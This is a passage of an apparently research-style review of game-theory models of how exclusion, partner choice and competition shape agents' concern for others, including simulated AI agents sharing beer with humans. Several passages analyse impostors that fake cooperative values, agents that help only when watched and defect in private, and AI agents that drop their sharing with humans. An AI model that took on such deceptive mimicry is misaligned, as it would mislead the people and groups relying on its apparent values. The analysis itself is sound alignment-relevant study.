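Here, complexity costs protect a population that also behaves selfishly. Concern for others returned only when agents played more than one game. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated ten agents over 30 rounds, with two versions of the effort game. In most rounds, an agent switched to the best response to a randomly chosen member of the population. Calculating a best response cost 0.00001, and the researchers varied the cost of storing each number.

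When storage was free, the population usually ended up behaving selfishly. With k = 0.5 in some games and −0.5 in the rest, a storage cost of 0.0015 let agents with an α take over in every mix tested. An equal mix produced altruism. When 90% of the games had substitutes, total payoffs were close to the lowest of any run.

The storage cost in that result is 150 times the cost of calculating a best response. DiGiovanni and colleagues admit that this might look unrealistically large, but argue that an agent develops the ability to reason once and has to learn and recognise a new rule for every situation. That seems reasonable, although the simulations don't show how large either cost is for any real agent. The simulations also leave out the secret handshake, and DiGiovanni and colleagues only conjecture that a high enough cost would keep it out when agents play many games.

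None of this deals with impostors, because the model assumes that agents know each other's preferences. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a substantive assumption and cite a 2019 model by Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin, in which the ability to send false signals evolves along with preferences. The stable outcomes in that model also depend on the size of the penalty for cognitive complexity. The impostor with a fake α of 1 gains 0.021 per interaction, so deterring it would take a penalty for deception larger than that, or roughly ten times the storage penalties in the simulations.

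### Inferring values from conduct

DiGiovanni and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that agents can, under certain conditions, learn each other's preferences if they interact repeatedly and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If an agent gives up c to provide someone else with b, with no prospect of a reward, its α must be at least c/b, and if it refuses, its α is at most c/b. An observer who sees the agent's choices about enough different favours can narrow the range of α.

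In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) build an agent that makes this kind of inference and acts on it. Their Bayesian Reciprocator maximises its own payoff plus each other agent's payoff multiplied by the probability it assigns to that agent being a Bayesian Reciprocator too. This probability is its α towards that agent, which starts at 0.5 and can move between 0 and 1.

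In the donation game, a Bayesian Reciprocator gives as long as it believes the chance that its partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator is above 1/3. Suppose a partner could be a Bayesian Reciprocator (50%), selfish (25%) or unconditionally altruistic (25%), and that agents act wrongly by accident about 1% of the time. If the partner gives on the first move, the belief rises to about 66%. If it refuses, the belief drops to about 2% and the Bayesian Reciprocator stops giving. Refusing someone who has just refused to help is much weaker evidence of selfishness, because a Bayesian Reciprocator might do the same. To tell the two cases apart, the agent estimates what its partner believes about it by working out what anyone would conclude from the events both of them have seen.

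Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested Bayesian Reciprocators in evolutionary simulations against selfish and altruistic agents. The program drew new costs, benefits and options for each decision, so agents never faced the same one twice. Populations had ten members, and those with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. When pairs interacted only once or twice in private, selfish agents did best. With three or more interactions, Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type. With nine, they beat selfish agents as long as fewer than 30% of actions were mistakes.

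They could also succeed when no pair met twice, if enough interactions were public. In this setting, misperceiving others' actions did more damage than making mistakes when acting. When every interaction was public, cooperation collapsed once observers misperceived about 7.5% of actions. Such errors leave members with different beliefs about the same agent, while each assumes that the others saw what it saw.

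In other simulations, Bayesian Reciprocators played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against competitors that included fixed rules such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. The fixed rules stopped sustaining cooperation when more than about 10% of actions were errors. Bayesian Reciprocators still won at error rates two to three times as high, because they treat a single defection by a trusted partner as a probable accident.

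These results make it more plausible that a group could detect its members' values without seeing them directly. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also argue that nobody can fake the Bayesian Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it, since others can identify an agent that only looks cooperative after it defects a few times. The argument holds for the selfish agents in their simulations, which consider one decision at a time and never give up any of their own payoff to help others. A selfish agent that planned ahead could cooperate for as long as its reputation was worth more than what it gave up, and then defect in the last interaction or in private. Tit-for-tat and similar rules cooperate without valuing anyone's payoff, but they don't wait for a safe moment to defect.

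The Bayesian Reciprocator values only agents it believes to be like itself, so once it has identified an unconditional altruist, it gives that agent's payoff almost no weight. If an agent raised its α towards everyone in the hope of being accepted by a group of Bayesian Reciprocators, they would eventually stop giving in return. The agent would have to make its concern conditional, as theirs is.

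Small concessions are harder to detect than the differences between types in these simulations, where agents are either fully selfish or capable of valuing a partner as much as themselves. An agent with α = 0.05 behaves differently from a selfish one only when a favour gives the other agent more than 20 times what the helper gives up. A group would need to see several such favours to notice the change. A selfish agent could do the same favours while giving up very little if it expected the group to be watching.

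## Which values exclusion selects for

Even if a group can't detect small concessions, exclusion could still affect which agents do well. In the simplest models, each agent follows a fixed rule rather than acting on values, and rules that earn more become more common.

### When excluding others pays

In *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, Sasaki and Uchida (2013) model groups whose members can each contribute 1 unit to a common pool. The pool triples, and all members share it equally. In a group of five, a contributor gets back only 0.6 of the unit it put in, so it does better by free-riding. If all five contribute, each gains 2 units overall.

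Suppose some contributors also fine free-riders, at a cost of 0.03 per free-rider. A lone punisher among four free-riders loses 0.4 on its contribution and 0.12 on the fines. Free-riders in other groups do better because they break even, so punishment can't spread when it is rare. If the contributor instead spends the 0.12 on excluding the four free-riders from the pool, it keeps all 3 units and earns 1.88, while the free-riders get nothing.

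For a group of n, a contribution of c, a pool that grows by a factor r and a cost of γ for each exclusion, a lone excluder earns

c(r − 1) − γ(n − 1)

This is positive when γ is below c(r − 1)/(n − 1), which is 0.5 in the example. Sasaki and Uchida find that excluders can take over a population of free-riders below that threshold. Above it, they can do so only if they are already common. If γ is 1, for instance, they must make up more than half of the population at the start.

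Excluding free-riders lowers the excluder's own payoff, so contributors who leave it to others do better than the excluders in the same group. But unlike excluders, they sometimes end up in a group with free-riders whom nobody excludes. With γ = 0.03 and a few new free-riders continually appearing, the population settles at about 63% excluders, and the rest are contributors who don't exclude. About 5% excluders would be enough to stop free-riders from spreading. Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2017), in *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations*, also find that exclusion beats the corresponding kind of punishment when the two compete directly.

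All this assumes that excluders lose little or nothing in spotting free-riders. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) drop this assumption in *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions*. Their groups of five play ten rounds on average. Excluders lose 0.1 for monitoring and 0.4 for each free-rider they expel, and expelled free-riders keep what they have already gained.

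If the expulsions come by round 8, the population cycles. Excluders displace free-riders, contributors who gain by not monitoring displace excluders, and then free-riders return. If the expulsions come in round 9, free-riders take over permanently. A lone excluder that expels four free-riders ends up 1.5 ahead in round 8 but 0.9 behind in round 9. Exclusion therefore has to come early, and even then agents have no reason to keep monitoring once the free-riders are gone.

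Admission rules also affect whether cooperation lasts. In simulations from *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014), cooperation lasted when every member had to approve a candidate, but not when anyone could join.

### When agents can leave

Agents can also exclude a partner by walking away. In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) simulate pairs playing a repeated donation game. Either agent can leave after any round and find a new partner, who knows nothing about its past.

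This freedom makes it harder for partners to deter each other from withholding help. With the same payoffs as in the earlier donation game (1 given up, 3 received), each agent earns 2 per round if everyone helps from the first round. An agent that accepts help, gives none and leaves can earn 3 in every round by repeating this with new partners. So there is no equilibrium in which everyone helps from the start.

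One remedy is for partners to withhold help in the first round, so that a cheat loses something by starting again with someone new. Graser and colleagues compare two rules that begin this way. Under the first, an agent stays with a cheat but never helps it again. Under the second, the agent leaves. If a partnership has an 80% chance of surviving each round, agents earn 1.6 per round when they all follow the first rule or all follow the second. A rare agent that never helps earns 0.48 per round among agents that stay, but 1.33 among agents that leave, because their leaving frees it to exploit someone else.

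Even so, the option to leave raised cooperation by 42% on average across the settings Graser and colleagues tried. Cooperators who leave cheats eventually find each other and stay together, so the cheats mostly meet other cheats. Populations in which nobody cooperated also escaped that state sooner. This assortativity results from the agents' own choices, whereas Alger and Weibull took it as given when they derived the preferences of *homo moralis*.

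But a selfish agent could follow any of these rules. If the other four members of a group contribute and one of them excludes free-riders, an agent earns 2 by contributing and nothing by free-riding. An agent with α = 0 that foresees this will contribute. Exclusion can therefore sustain cooperation without changing what anyone values.

### Choosing partners by their preferences

*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies values directly. Its agents' preferences determine both whom they pair with and how they play. Every agent ends up with a partner, so exclusion here means that an agent's preferred partners would rather pair with someone else.

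Partners first agree on how to play. They may use a random device that privately recommends an action to each of them. The agreement is a correlated equilibrium if neither agent would do better, by its own preferences, to ignore its recommendation while the other follows its own. For example, two friends who want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities could flip a coin to choose one, and neither would then want to go off alone.

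An outcome is stable if every pair plays a correlated equilibrium and no two agents would both strictly prefer to leave their partners, pair up with each other and play some other correlated equilibrium. Both conditions are defined by the agents' own preferences, not their material payoffs.

In Wang and Wu's model, a type prevails if it is evolutionarily dominant, meaning that its average material payoff is at least as high as any rival's at every population share and in every stable outcome. A type is dominated if some rival never earns less than it does and, at every population share, earns more in at least one stable outcome.

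### Why selfish and fully efficient agents lose

In one of Wang and Wu's games, each agent either yields or takes. If only one yields, it gets 2 and the other gets 8. If both take, each gets 3. No combination gives the pair more than 10 in total.

Selfish agents always take, because taking earns them the most whether their partner yields (8) or takes (3). They can't agree to toss a coin over who yields, because the loser would take anyway. So they earn 3 each, while agents who can keep such an agreement average 5. Partner choice doesn't help selfish agents, because the only partners willing to pair with them can't keep the agreement either.

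This weakness depends on the game. Wang and Wu prove that selfish agents prevail whenever they can sustain the highest total payoff as a correlated equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, two selfish agents who agree to cooperate get 3 each and neither gains by defecting. They can leave any partner who won't agree, so the threat of losing partners gives them no reason to concede anything.

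An efficient type, in Wang and Wu's terms, cares only about the pair's total payoff, which is the same as α = 1. Such agents can keep the agreement to toss a coin, but they are just as content with a partner who always takes, since 2 + 8 and 5 + 5 are both 10. Some may therefore stay in pairs where they get 2 and the partner gets 8. If half of the population is efficient and a fifth of the efficient agents are in such pairs, the efficient type averages 4.4 and the exploiting type averages 5.6. Full concern is safe from exploitation only if every way of reaching the highest total splits it equally.

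It might seem that something in between would avoid both problems. If an agent gives a weight of 1 − w to its own payoff and w to the pair's total, its utility is

(1 − w) × own + w × (own + other's) = own + w × other's

So the mixtures of selfishness and efficiency are exactly the preferences that α describes, with α = w. Wang and Wu show that for every α strictly between 0 and 1, there is some game in which the corresponding type is dominated.

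In a donation game, for example, agents with α = 0.5 won't give up 1 to provide a partner with 1.5, because that takes an α of at least 2/3. They gain nothing from each other, while agents who do each other this favour gain 0.5 each. An agent with any α below 1 refuses some favours that would give the partner slightly more than the agent gives up.

But such a type doesn't lose in every game. In the game of yielding and taking, yielding against a taker is worth 2 + 8α and taking is worth 3 + 3α, so agents can keep the agreement once α reaches 0.2. They also avoid exploitation if α is below 1. For example, an agent with α = 0.5 values a 2–8 split at 6 and a coin toss with one of its own kind at 7.5, so it leaves a partner who always takes. Agents with an α of at least 0.2 but below 1 therefore prevail in this game.

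The losses can also be small. An agent with α = 0.9 refuses a favour only when the receiver would gain less than about 1.11 times what the agent would lose, so it misses a net gain of at most about 0.11 for each unit it would have given up. Wang and Wu's result shows that no α below 1 does at least as well as every rival in every game. That is a very demanding standard, and an agent that plays many games could still do well with a high α.

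The result is less encouraging for a small first concession. An agent that moves from 0 to 0.1 in the game of yielding and taking still can't keep the agreement, so two such agents earn 3 each, as before. An agent that does cross the threshold also needs others like it. Wang and Wu assume a population so large that even a rare type has many members who can find each other, but a single agent that rewrites its goals may have no similar partner to leave for.

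### Two types that prevail

Wang and Wu identify two types that prevail in every game when agents can see each other's preferences. Neither type adds up the two agents' payoffs with a fixed weight.

The "morally constrained selfish" type puts efficiency first. Its utility is its own material payoff if the pair's actions produce the highest possible total, and 0 otherwise, which is worse because Wang and Wu set all material payoffs above 0. In the game of yielding and taking, such an agent will yield if that is its part of the agreement, because taking would lower the total. But it would rather be the one who gets 8, and it doesn't mind that its partner gets 2.

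Two morally constrained selfish agents can always find an efficient agreement and toss a coin over their roles. Each then expects half of the highest total, or 5 in this game. Any that earn less can leave their partners and pair with each other. No pair earns more than 10, so a rival's average can exceed 5 only if theirs falls below 5, which partner choice prevents.

The "parochial efficient" type cares about the pair's total payoff, but only when its partner is of the same type. With anyone else its utility is 0, however much it earns. These agents therefore pair only with each other and play efficiently. When one yields and gets 2, its partner gets 8, so the type averages 5. Outsiders can't exploit this generosity because these agents never pair with them.

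### What hidden types change

Wang and Wu also consider agents who can see each other's public labels but not their types, and who know how common each type is among the agents with a given label. Two agents will leave their partners for each other only if the new arrangement is attractive even when other types with the same label join in and play differently.

This can trap morally constrained selfish agents. In another of Wang and Wu's games, the yielder gets 2 and the taker gets 4, and their total of 6 is the highest possible. Suppose half the population has label A and half has label B. Every A pairs with a B and yields. Morally constrained selfish agents make up 40% of the As and none of the Bs. All the other agents in both groups belong to a rival type that always takes when it faces a morally constrained selfish agent.

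If two morally constrained selfish agents could recognise each other, they would leave and toss a coin, for an expected 3 each. But when one of them proposes this to other As, 60% of those As might accept and then take regardless of the toss. Its expected utility from proposing is therefore 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, less than the 2 it already gets. So it stays, and its type averages 2 while the rival averages 3.25. Wang and Wu prove that this type is dominated under hidden preferences whenever there is only one efficient way to divide the roles and one role has a higher payoff.

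Parochial efficient agents in the same position would leave. They get no utility from their current partners, who are all of the other type. Proposing an efficient agreement to other As gives them a 40% chance of meeting their own type, for an expected utility of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. An outsider who accepts and then cheats lowers their material payoff but not their utility. They keep re-sorting until partners always share a label, and they play efficiently with each other. Their type then averages half of the highest total, so it prevails in every game even when types are hidden.

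It is less clear how much we can infer about detection from this result. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent that shared a label with parochial efficient agents would defect, so the pairs with that label couldn't all play efficiently, and the outcome would be unstable. When the rivals are selfish agents, outcomes are therefore stable only if labels already separate the two types. Wang and Wu suggest that re-sorting could produce such labels if everyone could observe who moves and how they behave afterwards, but they analyse only the stable outcomes, not the process that leads to them. An impostor that cooperates until the last moment could slow that process.

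### Concern for members only

If parochial efficient agents prevail, exclusion has selected for real concern, but only for fellow group members. Such an agent helps another member whenever this raises their combined total, whether or not anyone sees it, which is intrinsic cooperation in the sense used here. The agent has no reason to give an outsider the same help.

A newcomer can't win acceptance from parochial efficient agents by degrees, because they respond to a partner's type and not to the size of its α. If it raised its α to 0.3, or even to 1 towards everybody, they would still treat it as an outsider. To be accepted, it would have to adopt all their preferences at once, including their indifference to outsiders.

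The model doesn't make concern for one's own type inevitable, though. Wang and Wu describe a population with two equally common types. Each agent values the payoffs of the other type as much as its own payoff, but doesn't care about the payoffs of others of its own type. The agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 4, mutual defection gives each 3, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 1. Agents of different types pair up, cooperate and get 4. If one type becomes more common, its surplus members have to pair with each other and get only 3, which pushes the type's share back down.

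Experiments could test whether people's concern is parochial in this way, but experimenters usually assign partners, which makes parochial concern hard to detect. Wang and Wu propose letting participants talk and choose partners, then measuring how much weight they put on their partners' payoffs and on other people's.

Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, reach a harsher result without partner choice. In their model, agents meet at random, can nearly always see each other's types, and can have preferences that depend on the other agent's type. Some types treat their own kind one way and do as much damage as they can to everyone else. These types are stable in every game where members earn more from each other than an outsider can guarantee itself against their hostility.

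Members don't have to treat each other very well either. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose each member independently cooperates with other members half of the time and always defects against outsiders. Members then average 3.25 with each other, while a newcomer gets at most 3 from them. A more cooperative type can't use the secret handshake to invade, because members recognise the newcomers and turn hostile. In Wang and Wu's model, agents dissatisfied with inefficient play can find better partners. If agents can't choose their partners, hostility to outsiders can protect a mediocre group.

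Herold and Kuzmics also find that preferences that treat all types alike are vulnerable in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Some agents may come to adore a type that doesn't yet exist. This doesn't affect what they earn, so they can become common by chance. If the adored type then appears, it can exploit them. The argument requires a particular sequence of accidents, but it suggests that even a population that cares about everyone might not keep those values indefinitely.

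Could members instead use exclusion to protect outsiders? Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, simulates AI agents that run farms and trade hops and barley to make beer. They can send some of the beer to humans or invest it in expanding. Each agent has a written constitution that its trading partners can read and that it revises between rounds. The humans give nothing back, so giving them beer slows an agent's growth and doesn't help other agents.

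Selfish agents soon replaced those whose constitutions merely told them to share with humans. Sharing lasted longer when agents also refused to trade with those who didn't share, but it eventually collapsed. Chassang also tried a recursive rule, under which agents trade only with those who follow the same rule. This rule lasted even longer, but collapsed more abruptly once selfish agents had become established.

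To see why, suppose that agents with the recursive rule send half of their beer to humans and make up a share z of the population. They find an acceptable partner with probability z and invest half of what they make, so they grow in proportion to z/2. Selfish agents can trade only with each other but invest everything, so they grow in proportion to 1 − z. The sharing agents grow faster only if z is above 2/3. If z is below 1/2, refusing to trade with selfish agents slows the sharing agents' growth by a larger fraction than it slows the selfish agents' growth.

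Chassang got the best results from "pragmatic" enforcers, which share with humans and refuse selfish partners only when the enforcers form a large enough majority. In the simulation, they shared more, and for longer, than agents with the other constitutions. When they are in the minority, they trade with anyone and stop sharing, so whether humans receive a share still depends on which agents are in the majority.

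## How far competition for partners raises concessions

According to the third premise, exclusion has to make each larger concession, not only the first, benefit the agent that makes it. Competition for partners might do this. If agents compare potential partners and prefer the most generous, an agent that was generous enough last year may be excluded once its rivals offer more. Biologists call this competitive altruism.

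But agents compete through their actions, so competition can increase helping without increasing α. In the simplest effort game, effort x lowers the agent's own payoff by x² and raises its partner's by 3x, and an agent that expects nothing in return puts in 1.5α. An effort of 0.6 could therefore come from an agent with α = 0.4, or from a selfish agent that doesn't want its partner to leave.

### How cooperation and choosiness rise together

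McNamara, Barta and colleagues (2008) simulate this kind of escalation in *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*. Each agent inherits how much effort it makes for a partner and the least effort it will accept from one. Both traits stay fixed for life, whatever its partner does. Yam explains in *Choosiness for Cooperation* that either agent can leave after each round, in which case both get new partners at random.

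With the payoffs of the effort game, the process could go like this:

1. Most agents put in about 0.5, but mutation produces some that put in 0.4 or 0.6.
2. An agent whose partner puts in 0.4 would receive 0.3 more per round from a typical partner. If changing partners lowers its payoff by 2, leaving pays as long as the new partnership lasts at least seven rounds. Choosy agents therefore become more common.
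3. An agent that puts in 0.4 now keeps losing partners, which lowers its payoff by 2 each time. Putting in 0.5 would lower it by only 0.09 per round, so more generous agents become more common too.
4. Once typical effort has risen to 0.6, a partner that puts in 0.5 is worth leaving.

The University of Bristol's *Why it pays to be choosy* gives two conditions for the second step. Better partners must exist, and an agent needs enough time left to benefit from one. Because of the second condition, McNamara and colleagues suggest that long lives favour cooperation. If both conditions hold, cooperation can evolve even in a population that starts out uncooperative.

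The first condition requires lasting variation. If every agent put in exactly 0.5, nobody could gain by leaving, and selection would no longer favour choosy agents. Less generous agents could then spread because their partners would put up with them. McNamara and colleagues find that the final level of cooperation depends critically on the amount of variation that mutation and similar processes maintain. In *Variation and the response to variation as a basis for successful cooperation*, McNamara and Leimar argue more generally that differences between individuals can change the nature of a game, so a model that leaves them out may give the wrong answer. If concessions lead all members of a group to become equally cooperative, those members may lose their reason to be selective.

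A larger loss from changing partners gives agents more reason to concede, because being abandoned hurts them more, but also less reason, because their partners are less willing to leave. Each further concession also lowers an agent's payoff by more than the last. In the effort game, going from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers it by 0.09 per round, but going from 1.4 to 1.5 lowers it by 0.29. If losing a partner always lowers the payoff by 2, the first increase is worth making if it prevents one separation every 22 rounds, and the second only if it prevents one every seven.

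None of this requires agents to care about their partners. An inherited α would produce a fixed effort in this game, so the process could in principle raise α from 1/3 to 0.4 as effort rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but it would favour an inherited habit of working at 0.6 just as strongly. Because both traits are fixed, the model leaves out selfish agents that stop cooperating in the last round.

### Escalation beyond what benefits the pair

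Geoffroy, Baumard and André (2019), in *Why cooperation is not running away*, study how far competition for partners raises investment in cooperation. They use adaptive dynamics, a method that checks whether a rare mutant with slightly different traits would spread. In their first model, an agent's demands don't depend on its own contribution. If agents lose little by changing partners, investment can rise past the level that is best for everyone. If they lose nothing, investment rises until it cancels out the whole benefit, and agents end up no better off than if they had never cooperated.

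The effort game has the same range of outcomes. The last column of this table gives the α that would produce each effort without competition for partners.

| Effort by both agents | Each earns | α that would produce this effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1/3 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4/3 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 5/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |

Two agents do best when both put in 1.5. Suppose a few agents put in 1.6 while everyone else puts in 1.5. An agent that finds one of these few receives 4.8 per round instead of 4.5. Its partner loses an extra 0.31, but that doesn't affect the agent's own payoff. If agents lose nothing by waiting, they should hold out for 1.6, and those that offer 1.5 have to match it or stay alone. The same pressure exists at every level up to 3, where having a partner is worth no more than being alone.

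Agents would have to value their partners' payoffs twice as much as their own to reach an effort of 3 out of concern alone. A selfish agent would put in the same effort if it couldn't find a partner otherwise. So extreme generosity in a competitive market is poor evidence of a high α. The competition might also select against concern. If partners judge only the effort they see, an agent with a positive α gains nothing over a selfish agent that works equally hard when watched, and it gives up some of its own payoff when nobody is watching.

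In Geoffroy and colleagues' second model, agents can adjust their choosiness to their own level of cooperation. As the loss from changing partners approaches zero, cooperation now settles at the social optimum, because agents end up with partners like themselves. In the effort game, an agent that puts in 1.6 would no longer accept a partner that puts in 1.5. It would wait for another agent at 1.6, and each would earn 2.24. Two agents at 1.4 would also earn 2.24 each, while two at 1.5 would earn 2.25 each. Selection in effect acts on whole pairs, so it favours the effort with the highest total payoff.

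Agents with α = 1 would also make an effort of 1.5, as would *homo moralis* with κ = 1, the stable value when agents only meet their own type. But a selfish agent would choose 1.5 too if it knew its partner would match its effort. The result therefore supports the idea that competition can produce full cooperation, but not the idea that it produces full concern. Wang and Wu also find that partner choice favours efficient play, and neither of the types that prevail in their model has a fixed α.

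Even with fixed demands, the escalation may stop early. Geoffroy and colleagues acknowledge two restraints that McNamara and colleagues' model includes. Agents can die while searching for a new partner, which makes leaving riskier. Available partners also tend to be less cooperative than average, because cooperative agents spend more of their time in partnerships.

### When better partners are hard to find

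Two related models show how easily competition can fail to start. Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, simulate 500 agents who work in pairs and divide what they produce. One agent in each pair proposes a division, and the other decides whether to accept. At first, every agent keeps everything when it proposes and accepts any partner when it decides. How much an agent loses by changing partners depends on how quickly agents meet compared with how quickly partnerships end. If meetings are frequent and partnerships last, agents lose little by being picky.

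When changing partners was easy, agents with equal productivity ended up sharing equally, and an agent whose partner produced twice as much gave that partner about two thirds of the product. When changing partners was hard, agents kept most of the product, even after thousands of generations. So exclusion put almost no pressure on agents who could not easily replace each other.

These proportional shares are also hard to explain with α. An agent dividing a fixed amount with any α below 1 does best by its own values if it keeps everything, because it values each unit more in its own hands. At α = 1 it doesn't care who gets what. Raising α from 0 to 0.9 would therefore not change how it divides the amount, but fear of rejection could lead a fully selfish agent to share half. A direct preference for fair division could also lead an agent to share half, and Debove and colleagues set out to explain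 that kind of preference.

Agents may also lack anything to do with a new partner. In simulations by Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021), in *Nothing better to do?*, 100 agents move freely between patches of resources. An agent that invests x alongside a partner investing y receives

5x + 5y − x²/2

which Ecoffet and colleagues scale down if the patch has too many or too few agents. Investing 5 is best for the agent itself, and 10 is best for the pair. Agents can see how cooperative those on each patch have been, and random variation ensures that some are more cooperative than others.

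When the ideal number of agents per patch was two, investment rose above the selfish level only if there were at least 50 patches, enough for every pair to have its own. With fewer patches, the agents were already crowded, so nobody benefited from attracting another. When the ideal number was three or more, cooperation didn't evolve in the settings Ecoffet and colleagues tried. One agent has little effect on the average quality of a larger group, so it gains little by making its patch more attractive.

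This weakens the case for competition within large groups, where the threat of exclusion might seem strongest. However, agents in this model can only choose where to go. They can leave an uncooperative agent but can't expel it, so it keeps its access to the resource.

### Competition for a share of everyone's help

Other models let agents help many others at once. Wild and Cojocaru (2016), in *Runaway Competition*, correct and extend a model that Pat Barclay published in 2011. Each agent gives an amount of help h, receives an amount r from the others, and earns

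mr/(mx + r) − h

Here m is the most an agent can gain from others' help, and x determines how quickly extra help loses its value. With m = 1 and x = 0.5, an agent that receives 0.5 gets half of the maximum benefit.

Another parameter, z, sets how strongly agents favour generous recipients. Each agent divides its help among the others in proportion to hᶻ, where h is the amount each recipient gives. If one recipient gives twice as much as another, it receives the same help when z = 0, twice as much when z = 1, and 32 times as much when z = 5.

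Barclay concluded that helping increases with the number of agents in the market, but Wild and Cojocaru find that it levels off. They split the population into two equal types whose members all give the same amount, and derive the amount at which neither type gains by giving slightly more or less. With z = 1 and the values above, each agent gives 0.185 in a market of 10 and 0.205 in a market of 100, but never more than 0.207, however large the market.

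The value of z has a much larger effect. For a very large market, their formula gives:

| z | Each agent gives | Each agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.366 | 0.057 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.725 | −0.133 |

Agents who all give the same amount earn the most when they give 0.207. Stronger competition raises giving above this amount and eventually leaves everyone worse off than if nobody had given anything.

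The losses depend on how agents search for improvements. In the simulations, agents change their help by tiny amounts and keep a change only if they expect it to raise their payoff. Agents that give 0.725 earn −0.133 and would earn 0 by giving nothing, but no small reduction improves their payoff. Gradual concessions can therefore trap agents at a level of helping that an agent with foresight would refuse.

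When z is above 1, the two types compete only if they start out giving similar amounts. Otherwise the more generous type settles at 0.207 and the other stops helping. With z = 5, a type that gives half as much as its rivals attracts so little help that it saves more by cutting back than it loses. If agents can also switch types, the unhelpful type disappears and everyone ends up giving 0.207. When Wild and Cojocaru let each of 200 agents set its own level of help, more of them gave nothing as z increased, while those who still competed gave more and earned less.

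This is a problem for the claim, because a selfish agent that faces a generous group starts far behind. If the group strongly favours its most generous members, small concessions gain the agent very little, and withdrawing may be its best option. An earlier paper, *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated agents that could choose and refuse partners. Cooperation emerged faster as a result, but some agents defected against each other a few times and then stopped playing. When tolerance could also evolve, populations typically came to reject anyone who defected even once against a cooperator, which would leave little room to improve gradually.

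The first step is also difficult in Wild and Cojocaru's model. If nobody else helps, a lone helper gets nothing back and earns −h, so at least two agents have to start helping at the same time. Help that doesn't lower the helper's payoff removes this obstacle. Suppose everyone provides 0.01 of such help as a by-product of what they do anyway, and z = 1. In a large market, an agent that adds another 0.01 attracts twice as much help as before and raises its payoff from 0.020 to 0.028. In the simulations, small amounts of by-product help made competition the only outcome, even where the competitors ended up with negative payoffs.

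Agents in this model have no preferences about anyone's welfare, so the model can't show whether α would rise along with helping. There is some reason to doubt that it would. According to *Strategies for cooperation in biological markets, especially for humans* (2013), people necessarily judge generosity relative to rivals, which can lead competitors to give strategically and even to attack or suppress others' helpfulness. An agent that valued the recipients' welfare would have reason to welcome a rival's help rather than suppress it.

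### Competition between preferences

In most of these models, the amount of help evolves. In *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson (2002) lets agents' preferences change instead. He starts from the economist David Levine's argument that neither self-interest nor altruism explains how people behave in bargaining and public goods experiments. People also seem to care about how altruistic the other side is. Rajiv Sethi and Eswaran Somanathan had shown that many such reciprocal preferences can survive evolution, but they suspected that fewer would survive competition with each other. Danielson tested this with agent-based simulations of various games, in which agents can have different reciprocal preferences.

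In some of the simulations, agents raced to what Danielson calls the "moral high ground". In others, preferences went through unstable cycles. When Danielson implemented reciprocal mechanisms, hierarchies emerged in which some cooperators exploited others.

Under a simple rule, competition to be more altruistic could turn into exploitation. Suppose each agent has a general level of altruism, and its α towards a partner equals its own level plus twice the difference between the partner's level and its own. Two agents at 0.4 then value each other at α = 0.4. In the donation game, an agent gives up 1 to give its partner 3, and does so only if its α is above 1/3. The two agents therefore help each other and earn 2 each.

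A newcomer at 0.5 values these agents at 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so it refuses to help them. They value it at 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so they help it. The newcomer gains 3 from each of them, and each of them loses 1. Newcomers also help each other, so their type spreads. Once everyone is at 0.5, an agent at 0.7 could exploit them in the same way.

General altruism rises at each stage of this example, and agents at the same level value each other more, but the leader gains its advantage by caring less about everyone below it. Its α towards the agents it actually meets has fallen from 0.4 to 0.3, although the change would look like a concession if judged only by the leader's general altruism.

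The cycles in Danielson's simulations challenge the ratchet idea more directly, because they show that competition can reverse changes in preferences as well as produce them. Salahshour and Couzin's populations also cycled, although their agents met at random. Danielson concludes that reciprocity is necessary but not sufficient for optimal cooperation, and expects interactions that evolve around reciprocity to be complex, non-optimal and resistant to change.

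## Do gradual commitments hold and keep rising?

Since competition can also undo concessions, a ratchet needs something that prevents reversals. Economists have studied cases where reversals are impossible, and the results are less favourable to cooperation than one might expect.

### When cooperation can only rise

In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) analyse two selfish players who each choose a level of cooperation in every period and can never lower it. Each increase lowers that player's own payoff and raises its partner's. The discount factor δ measures patience. With δ = 0.8, a payoff one period away is worth 80% of the same payoff now.

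Irreversibility protects a player because its partner can't retreat. But it also prevents the player from punishing a cheat by withdrawing cooperation, as it could in an ordinary repeated game. The player can only stop increasing its cooperation, so if its partner refuses to take the next step, the worst outcome is that both stay at their current levels of cooperation forever.

This rules out an immediate jump to full cooperation. Each player would do better to stay at zero while the other jumped, since the other would then have nothing left to withhold. The same problem arises with any last step, so cooperation has to keep rising towards a limit it never reaches.

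In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, a player at level c loses c²/2 per period from its own cooperation and gains an amount equal to its partner's level. The best level for both is 1. With δ = 0.8, the highest path the players can sustain is as follows.

| Period | Level of both players | Each earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.556 | 0.402 |
| 4 | 0.593 | 0.417 |
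| 5 | 0.620 | 0.428 |
| 10 | 0.689 | 0.452 |
| 20 | 0.736 | 0.465 |
| Limit | 0.800 | 0.480 |
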